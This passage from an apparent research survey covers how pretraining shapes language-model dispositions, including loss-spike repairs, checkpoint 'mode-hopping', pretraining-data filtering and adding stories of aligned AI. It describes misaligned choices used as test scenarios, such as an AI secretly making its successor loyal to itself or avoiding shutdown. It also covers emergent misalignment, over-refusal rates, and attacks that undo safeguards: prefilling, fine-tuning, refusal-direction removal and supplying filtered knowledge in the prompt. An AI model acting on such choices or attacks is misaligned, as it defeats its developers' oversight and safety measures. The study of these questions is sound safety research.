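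That fix targets a well-understood failure in which a head's attention scores become so large that the softmax puts almost all the weight on one position, and the head can no longer combine information from several. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce both quadruples the score.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that this failure also occurs in small transformers when the learning rate is high, so researchers can study it without training a huge model. Normalising the queries and keys prevents it in small models too. With this change, the team could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

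Wortsman and colleagues used smaller models to predict an instability in a larger one. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models' scores, which implied that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without normalisation would cross that line at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with its largest score close to the forecast. In a separate test, they forced the scores of a 10-million-parameter network to chosen values. The loss began to rise at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention. They studied slow divergence, so their success does not directly show that sudden spikes can be predicted.

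Moonshot AI kept the scores down by adjusting the weights themselves when it trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with a trillion parameters. After each step, a procedure called QK-Clip checks the largest score S that each head produced. If S is above a limit τ, it shrinks that head's query and key weights:

new query weights = √(τ/S) × query weights

new key weights = √(τ/S) × key weights

Moonshot set τ, the limit on attention scores, to 100 when training Kimi K2. If a head's score reached 400, clipping would halve its query and key weights, bringing the score down to 100. In a smaller model trained without clipping, scores had passed 1,000. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and after about 30% of the run its scores settled below the limit without further clipping.

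Training with Moonshot's optimiser can still be unstable. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that small GPT-style models trained with the optimiser oscillated or failed to converge at high learning rates.

DeepSeek traced its spikes to a different cause, extreme values in the layers where a router sends each token to a few expert networks. The routing seemed to make these values worse. Its engineers limited the values to a fixed range. They also set training to roll back a short way whenever a spike occurred, after which the router temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek does not explain why.

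*InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most spikes to extreme values and to rounding. When a computer stores numbers in only 16 bits, two experts' scores can round to the same value, which can change which expert the model uses. The developers began limiting extreme values partway through the run. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether loss spikes or their repairs change a model's dispositions. Developers judge repairs by the loss, the stability of training and benchmark scores, none of which would reveal a change in a trait such as honesty. Repairs could change dispositions because they alter the order of the data or the weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny changes early in training can lead to a different solution. But this gives no reason to expect a repaired model to behave better or worse. To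 test for an effect, a developer could start from a checkpoint before a spike, finish the run with and without the repair, give both models the same post-training, and check whether their behaviour differs more than it usually does between seeds.

### Reversals while the loss falls smoothly

The average loss can also hide large changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual texts can suddenly rise or fall while the loss on the whole corpus declines smoothly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found reversals that affect whole sets of questions, and they call this mode-hopping.

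The researchers tested saved checkpoints of two families of open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. They used only checkpoints from before midtraining, when the data were in random order, so no planned change in the data mix could explain the results. Each of their six tests invites a shallow answer that differs from the one the model would reach by doing the task.

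| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Examples call good reviews negative and bad ones positive, then comes "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Surprising truths | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
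| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | About 90 to 100 facts that fit one historical figure, then a question about another fact, such as the name of the person's doctor | None fixed | The fact that fits the person |

The test of repeated answers pits the copying done by induction heads against working out the answer. Repeating an earlier pattern is often the best way to predict text, so a model that copies here is applying a useful rule to a question where it doesn't work.

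On the successive-answers test with sums, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each gap between checkpoints is about 1% of the training up to that point. The test has 494 questions, and the scores are averages over four random selections of examples, so sampling error cannot explain the drop to zero.

The 494 questions are not independent, however. In the full test, the model sees 32 examples with answers from 1 to 32, so a model that continues the count will answer 33 to every question. A stronger tendency to continue the count could therefore turn hundreds of correct answers into wrong ones at once. The drop shows that one tendency changed abruptly, but the number of questions is weak evidence of how much else changed in the model.

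The persona test showed similar reversals. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger Olmo model could identify Hitler from harmless facts, such as the name of his dog, about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each persona has only five test questions, so a change on one can move the score by 20 points, but a swing of 75 points requires changes on several.

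The smaller Olmo model often gave shallow answers throughout training, and its score on a letter-counting test stayed near 0%. The larger model gave the intended answer more often but could suddenly lose the ability to do so. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal compute instead of equal numbers of tokens, the larger models had no advantage.

The reversals also affected what models learned from later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint could get the direction of the effect wrong for the run as a whole.

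### What could cause the reversals

Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the reversals. If all scores were noisy, the same checkpoints should also have varied on standard tests, but their accuracy on ten common datasets was stable. The reversals remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. Except on the persona test, the researchers compared these probabilities directly, so a model could not fail by putting its answer in the wrong format.

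The contrast with ordinary tests may be less clear than those ten datasets suggest. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that scores on ordinary tasks also fluctuate during pretraining, both for whole tasks and for single examples. Averaging checkpoints or combining their outputs made the scores steadier. Some instability is therefore normal, but the amount in the Olmo result is unusual.

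Instability at the edge of stability was another possible explanation for the reversals. If the weights were swinging from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, a single training step might switch the model's answers. Wen and colleagues took one further step from saved checkpoints, using the saved optimiser state and random pretraining documents, and the answer probabilities hardly moved even at a learning rate of 0.01. They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should give weights near the valley floor if the weights are swinging around it. This reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them.

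These two tests rule out behaviour that reverses at nearly every step. They are weaker evidence against slower drift, because the saved checkpoints are many training steps apart. The partial success of averaging suggests that some of the variation is fluctuation around a common centre.

Wen and colleagues propose that circuits compete for limited capacity. A network learns shallow rules early, such as copying an answer or continuing a count, and later learns circuits that carry out the task. It can't fully develop all of them, so the recent training data determine which kind dominates. The two kinds presumably make similar predictions on most text, which would explain why the loss barely changes when dominance shifts from one to the other. If so, underspecification would cause differences between checkpoints of the same run, as it does between runs with different seeds.

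Some of their results fit this account. Reversals on one dataset were usually only weakly correlated with reversals on another, as one would expect if each involved a separate contest between circuits. With flipped labels, the correlation was 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and close to zero between judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic. Results on paraphrased versions of the same dataset rose and fell together. Correlations were higher in the larger models, so their behaviour was somewhat more uniform.

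Other work supports the general idea of competition within a network. *Training dynamics underlying language model scaling laws* attributes an early slowdown in the loss's decline to "zero-sum learning", in which improving on some examples makes the model worse on others. In larger models, the slowdown begins at a lower loss.

In a small experiment that tested the role of data more directly, Wen and colleagues continued pretraining an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three selections of the original data. They chose two selections because they had favoured particular behaviours in the original run, one counting on and the other doing the sums. They chose the third at random. The model kept switching when trained on the random selection, but settled on the intended behaviour when trained on either of the others. This is good evidence that data can control the outcome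 of this one test, starting from one checkpoint.

The account still has a gap, because nobody has identified which documents reversed the model's answers. The original data were in random order, so any two stretches of training contained nearly the same mix of text, and chance differences between them must have been enough to cause the reversals. Wen and colleagues also infer the competing circuits from the model's answers and did not look for them inside the network. In the summary of the first version of their work, a blog post from May 2026, they wrote that the data "decides" which circuits win. In the summary of the September version, they changed this to "may decide".

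They also looked for a warning sign inside the networks. Many researchers expect simpler solutions to generalise better, so the team calculated several measures of complexity from the networks' activity and gradients. The measures' average correlations with generalisation were between 0.35 and 0.56, but each was taken from the layer where the measure worked best, and a random measure chosen the same way reached about 0.4. The checkpoints that generalised well included both simple and complex ones by these measures. The team did not test the local learning coefficient, which Wang and Murfet used, so the result does not test that theory's version of simplicity.

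Wen and colleagues found reversals in both Apertus and Olmo 3, so they are probably not a quirk of one training run. But Apertus has only about 40 public checkpoints, compared with hundreds for Olmo 3, so it is harder to tell when its changes happened. No other team seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply.

Broad measures of behaviour can remain regular while individual abilities appear and disappear. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. It found that behaviour changed in highly consistent ways during pretraining across three architectures and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. This is compatible with mode-hopping, because text chosen to be ordinary rarely contains cases where a tempting pattern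 conflicts with the right answer.

### Choosing a checkpoint by how it generalises

Developers usually post-train the last checkpoint they have. If generalisation can reverse within 1% of a run, an earlier checkpoint might be a better starting point. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the larger Olmo model, one taken at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same post-training, in two separate experiments.

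The first fine-tuned the models on worked mathematical reasoning, then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second used 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, and tested resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. A model whose safety depends on refusing in its first few words will often fail this test.

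| Measure after identical post-training | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Robustness to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

The earlier checkpoint also did better than several nearby checkpoints and the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. More training improved performance on tasks similar to the post-training data, but did not improve science reasoning or resistance to attacks.

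The difference in robustness is large, and it matters for safety because both models had the same post-training. The GPQA result is less convincing. Guessing gives 25%, so both models were fairly weak. The 6.5-point gap amounts to about 29 questions on GPQA's main set of 448, or about 13 on its hardest subset of 198.

The comparison also used two checkpoints chosen for their extreme scores, so it shows that the toy tests can identify a useful starting state but gives little idea of how often they would. A stronger study would rank a few dozen checkpoints on the toy tests and publish the ranking before post-training them all. It would repeat each post-training run with different seeds, because Chang and colleagues found that the order of the safety-training data alone can affect how often a model fails to refuse.

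Developers usually midtrain a model before post-training it, but Wen and colleagues applied their post-training directly to the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint. They do not report whether its advantage would survive midtraining, which is far longer than the 20 billion tokens that separated the checkpoints with results of 81% and 0%. The experiment used only fine-tuning. In their May post, Wen and colleagues reported that an attempt to use reinforcement learning failed because the model's written reasoning quickly became too short.

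Testing more checkpoints takes little compute compared with pretraining another model, but it only lets the developer choose among behaviours that a run has already produced, rather than specify a disposition in advance. The six tests also measure honesty only indirectly, through questions about surprising truths. A model can correctly identify a surprising statement as true and still deceive a user about it.

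## Shaping dispositions by filtering and adding pretraining text

Developers can change the pretraining text by removing documents that teach something dangerous or adding documents that show the behaviour they want. Removal works best for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. The largest changes in dispositions so far have come from adding text, but in models much smaller than those companies sell.

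### Removing dangerous knowledge

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check or for a large model to read cheaply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, split the work between two filters. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 texts on the unwanted topics. The program keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which settles about 92% of the corpus.
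2. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain unwanted material. The program deletes those above a threshold.

The classifier is useful because words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text. In the midtraining data, 9.36% of documents had enough blocklisted terms to be checked by the classifier, which cleared nearly half of them and removed the rest (4.96% of all documents). Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

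O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist flagged. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has expert-written questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

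The effects of filtering also lasted when the researchers tried to undo them. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Fine-tuning had removed earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the topics that the filter had targeted. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal activity on harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out. An attacker has to teach a filtered model that knowledge nearly from scratch, whereas a safeguard added after pretraining can leave it in the weights for further training to uncover.

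The attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of a filtered model's ability to draw on information in the prompt by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

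The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, using documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Claude had also rewritten each document separately, so the false claims may not have been consistent enough for a model to learn.

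Knowledge of a particular virus is a good target for filtering because only a limited set of documents contains it. Dispositions are harder to isolate. Deception, for example, appears in novels, court reports and histories, and a model that had read none of them would probably be bad at recognising it.

### Filtering after the main pretraining stage

In October 2026, Moonshot AI filtered training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training corpus and from its reinforcement-learning tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This filtering took place after the original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the existing Kimi K3, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) specifies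 that Moonshot removed the data from midtraining and reinforcement learning.

Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security content in its general midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement-learning mix. It removed these and measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models on the same test.

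| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training added 48 points to Kimi K3's score with the data removed and would have added 57 without the removal, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. Filtering had a much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*, for at least two likely reasons. Kimi K3 had already been through its main pretraining, which presumably included a lot of text about security. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Moonshot removed the data from both stages at once, so we can't tell which stage mattered more.

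Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing model, and by its own measurements the released model is still worse at hacking than the best closed models. The result is a useful comparison from a very large model, but it provides little evidence about what filtering the original pretraining data would have done.

### When bad text makes correction easier

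Filtering can also have drawbacks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text. Models that had seen more of it produced more toxic text at first, but were easier to correct afterwards. They were also better at classifying toxic text, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with their representations of other things.

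A simple example shows why overlap matters. Suppose a vector t of length 1 represents toxicity in a network, and another vector s of length 1 represents informal language. A developer can remove toxicity from the network's activity h by subtracting the part that lies along t:

new h = h − (h · t) t

If s and t are at right angles, this correction doesn't affect informality. If their overlap s · t is 0.6, it removes 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of the informality signal from a text that is informal and not toxic. A model whose representation of toxicity overlaps less with its other representations can therefore lose toxicity with less damage to the rest of its behaviour.

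Adding toxic text helps only up to a point, because too much can make toxicity harder to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* does not give an ideal amount, but recommends judging a data mix by the finished model, not the base model alone. A developer who relied on the base model's toxicity scores would have removed text that later turned out to help.

### Stories about aligned and misaligned AI

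*Alignment Pretraining* is the clearest test of whether pretraining text can change a disposition. In it, Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in a model's pretraining data. Ordinary web text contains many stories about dangerous machines and articles about how AI might deceive people. A model that has learned from this text how AIs tend to behave might behave that way when addressed as an AI, which the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. It works through the alignment prior, their term for the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

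The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion tokens. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

- The unfiltered model saw the corpus as it was.
- The filtered model saw a corpus without most discussion of AI or stories about hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents.
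- A third model saw the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose misaligned actions.
- A fourth saw the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose aligned actions.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for each of the last two models. They were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

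To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on texts about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI that has to design its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned options offer something useful for many goals, such as resources or protection from being shut down.

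The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no documents written for them, so they test whether the effect carries over to new questions.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
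| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of aligned AI cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the first set of scenarios and by 34 on the held-out set. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the held-out scenarios also came from writing about AI safety and covered similar risks, so they do not show how far the effect extends to other kinds of behaviour.

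The case that stories of misaligned AI cause harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50% on this test, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The increase from 45% to 51% therefore brought the model to about the level of guessing, and it did not appear on the held-out scenarios. Each condition had only one pretraining run. Chang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests that a six-point gap could come from variation between runs, although nobody has measured that variation on this test. A 36-point drop is much harder to explain that way.

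Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets, which is better evidence that existing text about AI makes models more misaligned. However, it removed nearly all discussion of AI, including favourable discussion. The reduction may have occurred because the model was less influenced by stories of evil machines, or because it had few expectations about AI and chose as an ordinary person in the corpus would.

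Adding text worked much better than removing it. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents about aligned AI describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it. These documents show the model both the temptation and the reason to resist it. The filtered model was trained on very little text about such situations, so it may not recognise what makes one option harmful. Combining the two methods gave about the same result as adding the documents alone, so a developer could skip the filtering.

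Capabilities fell by a small but noticeable amount. After post-training, the model trained throughout on stories of aligned AI averaged 45% across seven benchmarks, against 49% for the unfiltered model. Most scores changed little, but accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Each condition was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of this would recur.

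### What happened after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models in the same way, first fine-tuning them on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then preference-tuning them on 270,000 pairs of answers. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining text included stories of aligned AI.

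The effect of the added stories therefore survived substantial further training. But the best base model became slightly worse after post-training, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch in subject matter. Their stories covered deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic language and requests for dangerous information.

Most surprisingly, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI, which had been the worst of the four base models, made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did, with or without the system prompt. It was still worse than the model trained on aligned stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories may have given the model a clearer representation of misaligned behaviour, which post-training could suppress more easily. This would be the same effect that others found with toxic text.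 The explanation is plausible, but they have not confirmed it, and the difference could also vary between runs.

Timing also seems to matter. When the researchers added stories of misaligned AI only near the end of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices more often, even after post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't always make such stories harmless.

The study also leaves out much of what companies now do. It used no reinforcement learning, and its models were too weak for tests of tool use or long tasks. Aligned stories also failed to prevent emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, so a model can choose well in thousands of written scenarios and still be vulnerable to a small amount of bad fine-tuning.

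### From safer documents to a first-person voice

Other researchers have tried different ways of giving models values during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained models to predict text conditional on how well it fits people's preferences. SafeLM, a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues, filters web text, rewrites unsafe documents as safer ones, adds examples of refusals and moral education, and marks harmful passages with a special token.

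In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose the more radical step of rewriting the pretraining corpus as the experience of a single "I" who reads, learns from teachers and talks to other people. A copy of *Moby Dick*, for example, might begin with that person saying that they are reading it today. The text would progress from simple ideas to difficult ones and express a chosen set of values from the first token onwards. They argue that current pretraining produces a mixture of everyone who wrote the corpus, and that post-training adds values as a thin layer on top. Because the "I" would connect the model's knowledge with its values, they expect it to be harder to use one without the other.

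The proposal draws heavily on how children grow up and includes no experiment. It also requires developers to settle on a set of values before training starts, which could make the base model less adaptable. Existing language models would have to do the rewriting, so the new text would reflect their values.

Three of the proposal's five authors later helped to test part of it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, left the original documents in place and inserted short comments written in the voice of the assistant they wanted. They began with a constitution, a written statement of the values that this assistant should have, and added the comments as follows:

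1. A classifier rated about 500 million documents for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers selected every document rated 3 or higher, plus a random set of harmless ones with the same total number of tokens. Together these made up about 10% of the documents.
2. For each selected document, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it, based on the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens.
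3. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special token that marks the change of speaker.
4. The model trained on the documents and reflections with the usual loss. Only the special token did not count towards it.

The model can thus still learn from a document about fraud, but a passage in the middle of it gives the assistant's view of the fraud. These reflections came to about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training text.

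To find out when the reflections matter most, Minder and colleagues compared five versions of the same model. The first had reflections throughout pretraining. The second had them only in midtraining, when the researchers showed it all the selected documents again but computed the loss only on the reflections. The third had every reflection at both stages. The other two had no reflections, and one of them did not learn from the harmful documents either. The first two versions learned from the same tokens overall, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing unusually well.

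They trained all the versions at two scales, with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Every version then received the same 300,000 example conversations. The tests covered three things:

- Multiple-choice questions tested whether the model followed the constitution.
- Moral dilemmas tested whether its values carried over to new situations. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them, even though patients might lose access to the drug.
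- Eight sets of attacks tested how easily people could make it comply with harmful requests.

At the larger scale, the models with early reflections followed the constitution best and chose the risky option in dilemmas less often. They ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the reflections only in midtraining had little effect on the constitution test and none on the dilemmas, but it made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks as adding them from the start did.

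The advantage of early over late reflections grew with scale on the harder tests.

| Test | Early advantage, 1.7 billion parameters | Early advantage, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |

Someone who had run only the smaller experiment could easily have dismissed early reflections as a way to change behaviour in dilemmas. The trend is encouraging for the method, but it rests on two data points, which differ in both model size and amount of text, and each version had only one seed. An early advantage of 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model therefore gives little basis for forecasting the advantage in a model a hundred times larger.

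The wording of the reflections mattered too. In tests at the smaller scale, models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries of the documents followed the constitution about as well as models trained without reflections. Adding reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, also worked less well than adding them to both. The variants resisted jailbreaks better while refusing only 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless requests. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better still, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests and followed the constitution least well.

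These results measure the probabilities that models gave to the listed options. Models of this size often hedge or refuse when asked to write an answer to a dilemma, so the researchers couldn't reliably score written answers. The method therefore still needs testing in models that can act on their choices.

### Persona binding

A persona learned in pretraining has little effect if the finished assistant does not use it. Minder and colleagues, who build on the persona selection model, use the term "persona binding" for connecting the finished assistant to the persona that their reflections introduced.

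Their post-training data encourage this connection. They kept ordinary user requests but had a language model write new answers, including first-person reflections based on the constitution. To test whether these answers mattered, they also trained models on the original answers to the same requests. Better answers would help any model, so the researchers subtracted the improvement in a model without reflections:

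binding effect = (P_new − P_original) − (V_new − V_original)

P is the score of a model pretrained with early reflections, and V is that of an ordinary model. Suppose the new answers make P 20 points better on dilemmas and V 5 points better. The binding effect is then 15 points, because that much of the improvement depends on what happened in pretraining. (The numbers are invented.)

In the experiment, early reflections improved choices in dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched the persona. Using the same special token in post-training made little difference. Matching answers mattered much less for following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. So for at least some values, pretraining helped only in combination with matching post-training. A company that bought a base model with a carefully made persona and fine-tuned it on standard conversations could lose the improvement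 in dilemmas without realising it.

Another test looked for values that could only have come from pretraining. The reflections cite numbered articles of the constitution. For each of five articles, the researchers deleted every post-training example that cited it, then gave the finished model requests for which the article was relevant. An ordinary model never cited the missing article. The model with early reflections cited it about 21% as often as it did when post-training included those examples. The reflections had therefore influenced its answers as an assistant, although a model can cite an article without following it.

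The binding was only partly robust. Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction most responsible for refusals and, in a separate test, changed the conversation format. Either change made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. Their advantage in values shrank but did not disappear. The same happened when the researchers trained finished models on 60,000 chemistry education examples. When this training included no safety examples, one measure of successful attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples restored both the models' values and their resistance to attacks.

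Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on the constitution test or the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but cannot add values that pretraining did not teach. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because they tried only one family of fine-tuning data and no reinforcement learning. A different method of post-training might still teach such values.

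### Does the text have to come early?

The two studies of added text seem to conflict on timing. Tice and colleagues also trained some models on their stories only during midtraining (roughly the last tenth of base-model training) and others only in the final 1%. In the base models, adding stories late had a larger effect than spreading them throughout training. After post-training, the model trained on aligned stories from the beginning made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final 1%. That difference is small for a comparison of single runs, and the late model was trained on only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

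Minder and colleagues found that late reflections did almost nothing for values. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Stories about AI | First-person reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| Added text | Documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice | Comments on ordinary web documents |
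| Amount added late | 500 million tokens, about a tenth of the full amount | All 2.7 billion tokens |
| Post-training | Standard conversations and preference tuning | Answers rewritten to match the persona |
| Test of values | Choices like those in the stories, plus held-out questions on similar risks | Questions about the constitution, plus dilemmas that the reflections did not target |
| Effect of late text | Nearly as large as that of early text | Small or absent |

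Model size is a poor explanation for the disagreement. The advantage of early reflections grew with model size, so if size were the cause, the 6.9-billion-parameter models should have benefited even more from early stories. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, since the full amount of late reflections failed while a tenth of the stories was enough.

How closely the added text resembles the test is a better candidate explanation. Stories in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers closely resemble questions about whether an AI should deceive its developers, so a model may be able to learn that pattern late in training and apply it directly. It has to generalize further to apply comments on web pages to an unfamiliar dilemma about a drug trial, and it may learn to do this more easily while it is still learning most of what it knows. The jailbreak results fit this explanation,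 because reflections on harmful documents resemble responses to harmful requests, and adding the reflections late worked well.

The constitution test fits this pattern less well, because late reflections barely helped even though the test's questions came from the same rules. The reason may be that the stories are explicitly about AI, so a model addressed as an AI assistant can apply them immediately, while the reflections come from a new speaker that post-training has to connect with the assistant. This could also explain why the stories worked with standard post-training but the reflections needed matching answers for the dilemmas.

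A direct test would train otherwise identical models with each kind of text added either early or late, then run both sets of tests on every model. It would need several seeds per condition and would be expensive. Until then, adding stories late in training seems to be a cheap way to change how a model behaves in situations that developers can describe in advance. The case for starting early is strongest for values that should carry over to situations nobody has listed, but the evidence for it comes from a single study.

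The effect of text added late in training can also fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the documents, because the model trained on them saw 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other version saw only 0.19 million. The document-trained model's advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

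Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study did not test adding documents early, so it cannot show whether their influence would have lasted longer. In Tice and colleagues' study, the effect of stories added late persisted through training on 2.15 million conversations, more than 400 times as many examples as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Tice and colleagues' models were also trained on about 100 times as much synthetic text, so the amount of late text may affect how long its influence lasts as much as the timing does.

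## How later training keeps, bends or overrides the pretrained starting point

Post-training usually uses far less text than pretraining, and some of what the base model learned survives it. For example, the effect of Tice and colleagues' aligned stories survived post-training. Later training can also change behaviour that its examples don't cover, in ways the developers did not choose.

### Alignment elasticity

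A small amount of fine-tuning can often undo a model's safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which the paper calls elasticity. It defines a model as elastic if a simple procedure can reverse an alignment step with much less data than that step used.

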